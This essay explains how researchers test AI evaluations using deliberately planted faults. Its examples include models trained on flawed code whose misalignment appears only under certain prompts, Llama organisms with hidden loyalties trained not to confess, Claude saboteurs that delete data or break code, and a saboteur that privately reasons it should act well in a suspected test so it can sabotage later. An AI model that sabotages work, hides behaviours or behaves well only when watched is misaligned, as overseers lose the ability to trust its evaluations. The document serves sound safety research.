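A detection curve can stay at zero however strong the fault is. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found this in *Conditional misalignment*, where they trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of ordinary helpful answers and computer code with hidden security flaws. Training only on the flawed code can make a model misbehave in unrelated conversations, for example by giving dangerous advice. The researchers tested for this misbehavior with eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck.

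With up to 90% flawed code in the training data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%. The researchers then asked the same questions with a system prompt that told the model to format its answer like Python code. With only 20% flawed code, the rates rose to 22% for GPT-4o and 31% for GPT-4.1. With 90%, they were 25% and 43%.

The researchers also trained models on recipes, some of which were for fish and contained poison. When a fifth of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

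These models would have seemed fine if tested only with the standard questions, and a better judge or more repetitions would hardly have helped. A team that plants a fault knows what the training data looked like, so it can write a few scenarios that resemble it. If the fault appears in those scenarios but not in the rest of the evaluation, the evaluation's other scenarios are too narrow. If it appears in neither, the training probably failed to plant it.

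### Tests on models trained to misbehave

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 model organisms by training versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. For each behaviour, they combined two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess to it. They ran each model through 50 scenarios written to bring out its behaviour, and all 56 showed it more strongly than the original Llama. Without this check, a failure to detect a behaviour could mean that the model didn't have it.

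An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. A run counted as a success if any guess was right, and the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation. The researchers also tried giving it summaries of conversations from Petri, an Anthropic tool that explores a model's behaviour from a list of starting instructions. The overall success rate fell to 30.9%, but the effect depended on the behaviour. Successes rose from 17 to 41 out of 64 for models that defer to users, but fell from 60 to 37 for models preoccupied with animal welfare.

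Sheshadri and colleagues explain that Petri's default instructions cover a fairly narrow set of situations, many of them opportunities for serious sabotage. A good result on one planted behaviour therefore doesn't show that an evaluation can find a different one.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) tested a version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. The team trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's own work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and prepared two harmless versions. Petri generated about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who didn't know which models were which had two hours to study the results and identified all five correctly.

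The automated part of the audit exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Petri's judge had nearly always flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but the evidence was lost when the software averaged the scores over thousands of them. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. An evaluation can have good scenarios and a good judge and still fail when the scores are aggregated. Reporting the worst few transcripts along with the average is an easy precaution.

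The two harmless versions misbehaved more than the Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic released, apparently as a side effect of their extra training. If the researchers had compared the saboteurs only with the released model, all three would have stood out by their average scores, and the audit would have looked much better than it was. The two harmless models would also have looked suspicious. A fair baseline for a trained organism is therefore a model that has had similar training without the fault.

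Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on the risks of its model Claude Mythos Preview, covers four such exercises. The audits succeeded in the first three but missed the model organism in the most recent. That model inserted flaws into code only under particular conditions of use, and the audit never created those conditions. A separate Anthropic system that monitors models in actual use did detect the behaviour.

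### Is planted behaviour too artificial?

A model instructed to flatter people may flatter everyone constantly and in the same words. A fault that develops by accident in training could be less consistent and harder to recognise, so an evaluation that detects the planted version might miss the natural one. Planted faults can also be missed. In an earlier test without human help, Anthropic's audit method identified seven of ten quirks. The quirks it missed included a prompted one that looks like an ordinary weakness, quietly doing poor work on research tasks.

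A fault trained into a model isn't necessarily realistic. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) used several training methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines in any military conversation. How easily researchers could find a quirk by examining the model's internal workings depended strongly on the training method. Similarly, Sheshadri and colleagues' most successful tool exposed more than 80% of the behaviours in models that had learned them from documents describing them, but it helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations.

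Wang and colleagues found that the training can also damage a model in ways that affect the test. One published set of organisms had learned to answer questions about buying cars with a single "yes" or "no". When asked to explain a decision, some produced no explanation, which made their hidden rule harder to discover. A crude organism can therefore be either harder or easier to catch than a natural fault. Among Wang and colleagues' own medical models, those that had kept more of their original abilities revealed more about a planted racial bias but less about a planted gender bias. These are only correlations, but they suggest that teams can't correct for artificiality by adjusting every result in the same way.

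Several steps can weaken the objection. Wang and colleagues recommend checking that an organism can still hold a normal conversation, answer general questions and reason in its usual style. They also recommend training on pairs of better and worse answers instead of on target answers alone, then blending the result back towards the original model. Using several training methods to produce the same fault shows whether a result depends on the method.

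The best approach is probably to let the fault arise in something like ordinary training. Anthropic did this with four versions of Claude Sonnet 4, using realistic variants of its own training process. Its automated audit rated all four as less aligned than their baselines. A short manual review found highly concerning deception in all four, though it also found some concerning behaviour in the baselines.

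### What if the model recognises the test?

A capable model may behave well because it has noticed that it is being evaluated. Gupta and colleagues saw repeated signs of this awareness in four of the 16 models they tested with Bloom: Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and Grok 4. In one set of tests, Sonnet 4.5 tended to show less of the behaviour being tested in conversations where it seemed aware of the test. It may have behaved better because it noticed the test, or unconvincing scenarios may be less likely to elicit the behaviour.

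In one test, an employee pressured one of Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs to release an AI model without permission. The saboteur refused, after considering in its private reasoning that the request might be a trap and that refusing could earn it trust and more freedom for sabotage later. A judge that saw only its actions would have given it an excellent score. The auditor could read the reasoning, and nobody had trained this model to hide its intentions there.

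Most model organisms can't help measure this problem, because they misbehave whether or not they notice the test. To build one that can, a team could add a sentence to the system prompt telling the model to behave normally whenever it suspects an evaluation. If the organism's score then falls to the baseline's, the scenarios are easy to recognise as tests. This would be a severe test of the scenarios, because a model told to look out for tests will probably be more suspicious than usual. As a next step for their own work, Treutlein and colleagues suggest training saboteurs that notice evaluations.

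Anthropic has tried to reduce the problem in two other ways. It monitors its staff's real use of a new model, where there is no test for the model to recognise, but ordinary work seldom includes the extreme situations that an evaluation can create. It also suppresses internal patterns associated with recognising a test, then repeats the evaluation. With Claude Mythos Preview, this led to modestly more cooperation with harmful instructions but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. Anthropic acknowledges that it has no direct evidence that the method would reliably expose a model that behaves well only in tests. To get that evidence, researchers would have to try the method on a model organism built to behave that way.
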